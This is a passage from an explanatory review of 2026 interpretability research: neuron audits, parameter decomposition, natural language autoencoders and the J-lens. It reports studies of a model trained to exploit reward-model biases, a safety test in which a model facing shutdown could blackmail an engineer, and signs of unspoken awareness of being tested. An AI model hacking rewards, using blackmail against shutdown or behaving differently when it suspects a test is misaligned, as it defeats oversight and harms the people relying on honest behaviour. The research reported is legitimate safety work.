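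For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, which depend on how far an audit goes into weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Because the audit covered only the preceding text, it also classed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was in fact detecting that "boat" came next.

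The 90% figure should be compared with the share of random directions that would pass the same audit. In the BERT study, random directions seemed to have a pattern about as often as neurons did. "Related" is also a loose standard, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Following a neuron through training is a good safeguard against this, because it can show whether "diy" came between "iy" and "do it yourself".

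Even if Cammarata is right about how such neurons arise, explaining why a neuron combines two things doesn't separate them. If the finished neuron still responds to "iy", anyone using it to detect home improvement would get false alarms from unrelated words containing those letters.

The essay spread widely, and one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a longer summary of the MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that others were less impressed. Christopher Potts, who helped to develop DAS, considered it little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the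 field. Neel Nanda was interested in the work but didn't think it changed the overall outlook for interpretability much. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because a researcher could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still understand almost nothing about how a million of them together produce an answer.

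### Predicting when a neuron fires

Potts's criticism of the essay was fair. Cammarata had called the essay a working hypothesis, and in November Goodfire followed it with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The study tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

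The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, choosing them separately for each token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. This shows that weak activations contribute little to the average prediction, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the strong activations are easy to understand. A network could be just as sparse if every neuron mixed several unrelated things, and the superposition hypothesis itself assumes that few things are active at once.

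Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drove a neuron each time it activated, and which later parts used its output. They then grouped these activations into *modes* by the neuron's role, so two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Rare modes hardly affect an average, but safety researchers are often looking for rare behaviour.

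AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways, and some results are more informative than others.

A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test has the same weakness as the detection score for SAE labels. The invented coffee feature got a very good detection score even though it missed most passages about coffee.

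The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a judge model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. The guesses reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that were recoverable, a score of 73% would mean that the guesses reduced the loss by about 0.0058. Each mistake counts in proportion to how much it worsens the model's predictions, so a description can't score well by getting only the unimportant cases right. But the 73% applies only to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activation range. The researchers found that the descriptions were most precise for strong activations, so the score would probably be lower over the whole range.

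The judge could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description includes something that drives the neuron. Because the test uses ordinary input, it avoids the objection that steering pushes a model into states no text would produce. It can't show whether the neuron also responds to things the description omits.

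All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Neurons have one advantage over transcoders on such texts because they have no reconstruction error. A graph of neurons therefore can't fill up with error nodes as the one for the scrambled request did. But the neurons' descriptions could still fail on a strange prompt if the agents wrote them from ordinary examples.

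### A smaller share of many more neurons

The 2.9% result also comes from only one model. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The researchers fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was much higher. The same thing happened in all four families of *dense* models, meaning models without separate experts:

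| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For someone who wants to understand a prediction, the number matters more than the share, because reading 286,000 descriptions at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. Some of the increase may come from the test itself, because larger models start with a lower loss, which makes 2.9% of it a stricter limit. The count also covers everything the model needs for its full prediction, while a researcher usually wants to explain one aspect of it. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at Transluce had shown a year earlier that circuits built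 from neurons can be small and faithful.

The reply also qualifies Goodfire's figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes all tokens. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together and needed to keep 12%.

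Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look more selective than they are, because the router has already sorted the tokens that each expert's neurons receive. In two such models, the researchers sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't repeated this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure, which their sparsity measurements don't address.

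### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most work on neurons starts with the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) started instead with w, the direction each neuron adds to the residual stream, and used a tool called the J-lens to translate these directions into words.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It has the same effect on the output in both cases, adding "John", though its inputs alone make it look clearly polysemantic. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

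In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can add one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once, so this result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The study also depends on the J-lens correctly identifying what a direction means, but the researchers checked some of their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

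They also looked at how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable, though one neuron's label isn't enough to read it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually not as well as probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also fallen short of probes. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. These are respectable results, given that neurons are already in the model and need no further training or labelled data.

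### Splitting the weights

Neurons are only one way to divide up a model's weights, and they cover only the MLPs. *Parameter decomposition* looks for the best way to divide all of the weights, including those in attention. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced the latest version in May, which they call VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

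W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Given an activation x, each piece measures how much of x lies along its direction v and outputs that amount along its direction u. Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. For example, you could split a matrix that copies a two-number activation into one piece that copies the first number and one that copies the second, or into one piece that copies whatever lies along (0.6, 0.8) and one that copies whatever lies along (−0.8, 0.6). If activations always lie along one of the latter two directions, the second pair is the better choice because each input needs only one of its pieces. VPD is trained to need as few pieces as possible on each input.

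An SAE has a similar objective, which can reward it for making up a feature to represent a common combination. VPD adds a requirement meant to prevent this. A second network gives every piece a *causal importance* between 0 and 1 on each token. The output must stay about the same when pieces with an importance of 0 are removed completely, partly or not at all, in any combination.

Suppose the model copies the two numbers separately, but the activation (0.6, 0.8) is very common. Training might add a third piece along (0.6, 0.8) and mark it as the only important one for that input. The output is correct when the other two pieces are removed, but if they stay in, they add another (0.6, 0.8), and the output is (1.2, 1.6), twice what it should be. During training, VPD searches for the combinations of removals that make the output most wrong, so it should find and penalise this kind of shortcut.

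Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, and about 205 at a typical token. When they allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders split their features as their dictionaries grew. If the VPD result holds for larger models, the method would avoid one of the main objections to dictionaries, that the list of parts depends on how many the researcher asks for.

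Whether the pieces reproduce the model's behaviour depends on how strictly you test them:

| What the researchers ran | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The right-hand column gives the point in the original model's training at which it was equally good. By this measure, the pieces that supposedly matter are about as good as a model that has had 12% of its training. Small changes in loss can therefore matter a lot, since 2.84 is only 4.8% above 2.71. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues call modest may be more serious than it sounds, although the conversion from loss to amount of training will differ from model to model.

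The pieces also aren't fully robust to the search for damaging removals. The model's output was still partly sensible after 20 steps of searching, but was ruined after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right amount of robustness.

VPD achieved a lower loss than transcoders with the same number of active parts, and a language model judge rated its parts about as coherent. Its loss was lower partly because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match the output of each layer. When the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, though its performance held up better when it was tested on an objective it hadn't been trained on.

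VPD can also produce attribution graphs. After "The princess lost", the original model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found 150 pieces that mattered for this prediction. Some carried information about femaleness forward from "princess", and others detected the verb and favoured words such as "her". When the researchers ran the model with only these pieces, the probability rose to 1.000. When they kept these pieces and searched for the most damaging way to remove others, it fell to 0.443. So the graph leaves out some of what the model does, including whatever normally makes it less certain.

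When Braun and colleagues built graphs without the search for damaging removals, the graphs were much smaller and often looked easy to interpret. But these graphs left out many pieces that were needed, and they often did far better at the task than the model itself, with nearly 100% accuracy. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on finding circuits. If they are right, a small, tidy circuit that predicts the correct answer is weak evidence about how the model reaches that answer.

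Splitting the weights doesn't remove polysemanticity either. One piece in the princess graph was active on female names and text about women, but also in various other contexts, many of them scientific.

The best evidence that the pieces correspond to something real comes from editing the model. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ";)". The researchers changed its output to promote the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as shocked faces. The side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though the edit didn't work quite as well overall. This is more convincing than turning a feature far up, because the researchers predicted a specific change from the piece's role and made it in the weights. But the model is about 500 times smaller than the one Tigges and colleagues studied, and Goodfire expects the method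 to need more work before it can handle larger models.

### How the parts interact

The dispute over superposition may be partly about where it occurs. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained model has something like superposition in the residual stream but not among its neurons. Superposition is harder to avoid in the residual stream because so many neurons write to it. In the small model that Braun and colleagues decomposed, the four layers have 12,288 neurons in total, and all of them write to a residual stream of 768 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, the directions they write in would have to overlap.

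Linsefors also argues that superposition in both the residual stream and the neurons would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. A neuron can filter out weak interference from the residual stream by staying nearly inactive until its input is strong. Superposition among the neurons would add new interference.

Another of Linsefors's reasons comes from VPD, a study Linsefors co-wrote. It found fewer pieces in use in the MLPs than there are neurons, so it gives no sign of extra mechanisms packed into them. The count is suggestive, but it comes from one small model. The important pieces also don't fully reproduce what that model does, so the count could be missing some mechanisms.

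If Linsefors is right, neurons may be easier to label than directions in the residual stream, but the connections between neurons will still be hard to interpret. Suppose one neuron writes along (1, 0) and a later neuron reads along (0.6, 0.8). The weight between them is 0.6, which looks like a strong connection. But if the earlier neuron fires only on French poetry and the later one only on computer code, the connection may never do anything useful, and it exists because the two directions have to share a small space.

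In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections *interference weights*. They expect these weights even between parts that researchers can interpret perfectly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between transcoder features went unused over millions of tokens because the two connected features were never active together. If researchers could identify interference weights reliably, they could remove them and read the remaining connections much as a programmer reads code. Turner and colleagues study the problem in a single-layer transformer by scoring each connection on how much it affects the output and whether it helps.

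Researchers can find out which connections in a large model matter by running the model on many texts and recording which neurons are active together. This account covers only what those texts activated. A connection that looks like interference across ten million ordinary tokens could still matter on an unusual prompt.

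## Can activations be translated into plain language instead?

Features, neurons and pieces of weight matrices all need labels before anyone can read them. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) skips this step by turning an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the method. Anthropic, where it was developed, has since used it to check new models before release.

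### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one of its input tokens and generates a description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and predicts the activation. Both are trained to minimise the squared error of the reconstruction. SAEs minimise the same error, but they reconstruct the activation from a sparse code, whereas an NLA reconstructs it from a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

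This loss does not require the text to be readable, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never had an activation as input. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about there. They trained the verbalizer to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the answers. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions, which raised the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs that skipped the training on Claude's answers, reconstruction improved while the text became garbled.

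An NLA can describe anything English can express, not just the features in an SAE's dictionary. But its verbalizer is a whole language model, whereas an SAE's encoder is little more than a weighted sum. Nobody can trace a phrase in the NLA's description back to part of the activation, and the verbalizer may add its own inferences.

### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A grader then used the NLAs' descriptions to answer five kinds of questions with known answers. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of that score came from the summaries it started with. The researchers also point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. This means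 the tests can't show that an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss, though they can still be used to compare NLAs.

A harder test was to audit the version of Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its training included invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it acted on 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited reward-model errors it had learned about. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea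 that connected them.

This is an advantage over SAEs, but it depended on the choice of layer. NLA explanations of a later layer never mentioned reward models, and the researchers knew from earlier work where to look. With only a search of the pretraining data, the agent found the invented documents almost immediately, and adding the NLA didn't help.

It's also unclear whether the NLA's information came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so it could have produced details from those documents that weren't in the activation it was describing. Those details would still be useful to an auditor, but they wouldn't be a translation of the activation. A useful control would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and see whether it still mentioned reward models.

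### Unspoken awareness of being tested

One of Anthropic's safety tests measures whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

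To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the model as aware if a grader flagged any of them. The grader flagged at least one description in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, in which the model never voiced suspicion. The same was true of 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

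Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from a direction for "this is a test" raised or lowered the measure, respectively, on all six evaluations they tried.

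These checks are weaker than they look. The first two compare different texts, so a verbalizer that only recognised the kind of text would pass them. One description that counted as awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise a format without believing that anyone is testing it. The steering check keeps the prompt the same, but the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can translate this direction when it is present, but it is weaker evidence about whether the direction was present in the unsteered model.

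The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, sampling 50 descriptions per transcript would flag 26% of transcripts. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons. On the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's open statements did, and even descriptions taken right beside such a statement didn't mention a test.

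### A wrong description can reconstruct well

Suppose a verbalizer writes "bread" whenever the text is about dogs and "ships" whenever it is about tax. The reconstructor can learn this code and return the right activation every time, even though every description is false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

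Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. These tests wouldn't detect the bread code, because the French translation would still mention bread.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner ran an experiment close to this invented case. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B from the usual summaries and another from deliberately false ones. The final explained variance was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. A language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The reconstruction score was therefore almost no help in detecting that the second NLA had been trained on false summaries.

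Even 7.6% is very low. Larger models do better, but fabricated claims are common in all the NLAs that researchers have checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's NLA made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. It was more reliable about themes than about details. For example, its description of a text on Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions. This pattern was found in claims about the text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for claims about the model's thoughts, since a verbalizer with a systematic error would repeat the error across tokens too.

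Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The text contradicted or didn't support 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet from the descriptions alone, a judge could pick the text's true continuation from ten options in 97–99% of cases. For example, one text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that a real name had just appeared, but gave three invented names. The 76–93% figure may overstate the problem, because the judge compared the claims only with the text. A claim that correctly described something represented in the model's activations but absent from the text would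 count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a reward that gives no credit for some true and useful descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer earns nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now identifies the activation as "right" and earns a reward. On Gemma 3 12B, this cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, still a majority, while the descriptions remained about as useful.

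Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and it ignored claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to trust.

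### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A description can also be accurate but add nothing to what the original text already shows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods of this kind and found that, on some of the usual tests, a language model given only the original text did as well as one given the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports a similar weakness in activation oracles, which answer questions about activations. The oracles often succeeded by paraphrasing nearby text, and they scored at or near chance on three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help.

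Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked whether such tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change what a model did. It did no better with an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. The result was the same for agents from three different model families.

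Descriptions usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is a hard test for NLAs because they aren't trained to find causes, but identifying causes is close to what people want when they ask why a model did something.

Bazzani and Mossing found a case where descriptions did add something. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen doesn't report when asked. Some of the gain could come from the verbalizer's training, which taught it to make such guesses unprompted. A Qwen trained to describe the text directly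 would be a fairer comparison.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model needs an NLA less. But auditors have no stronger model to use on the most capable models, which are the ones people most want to audit.

Between training iterations 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer dropped information that mattered less for reconstruction.

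### The J-lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a simpler method, the *J-lens*, which needs no second model to write a description. Shone and Dunlap used it to read neurons. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would affect the model's score for each token in its vocabulary, both immediately and later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a direction v for each token. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's J-lens score for an activation x is v·x, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

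For example, suppose the direction for "spider" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "ant" is (0.8, −0.6). The activation (1, 2) scores 2.2 for "spider" and −0.4 for "ant", so "spider" ranks higher. Researchers can also swap the two scores, which changes the activation to (1.52, −1.64). In a real model, the swap leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions together could describe any activation. The researchers define the *J-space* as the points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few token directions, usually at most 25. The part of the activations that lies in the J-space accounted for no more than 10% of their variation at any layer.

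Swap experiments show that the model uses what the lens finds. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

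Swapping the hidden step took effect roughly 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8".

In a further test, the researchers found the concept without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same hidden step. They then split the resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although that part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space part fixed.

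The lens misses a lot, however. When the model continued a passage with lines of regular length, it had to keep track of the number of characters, but no number appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the count. In another experiment, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. So even if an auditor finds no sign of deception in the lens, the model may still be using information related to it. The lens's readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the model. It covers only single tokens, and a list of words can't distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book", though an NLA description could.

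Much of the public discussion was about consciousness, because the paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human mind. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the two. The original paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space* (2026), a commentary published on Hugging Face, questions how new the finding is, since Lindsey and colleagues had already traced hidden reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The J-lens does add a way to read such steps without training a dictionary or labelling its features.

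### Testing for a faithful translation

A good test would change what happens inside the model while keeping the text as similar as possible. Bazzani and Mossing came close with multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong answer. Qwen chose some of these answers because of the mark and would have chosen others without it. A judge then used NLA descriptions of the mark to try to tell the two cases apart. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor a better NLA raised it further. The activation may contain little about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case a faithful translation could not include that information.

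Another approach is to edit a description and predict what the model will do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Odd answers became much more likely, and a change in a random direction had less effect. As with the earlier swap of Texas for California, the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. But the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The same method changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" about half the time.

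Some descriptions have also led researchers to evidence outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had translated questions but untranslated answers, and then found such examples. A vague or invented description is unlikely to lead to such a specific discovery, but published cases are usually the successes. To estimate how often NLAs are right about a model's thoughts, researchers would have to write down each hypothesis before checking it and also report the ones that failed.
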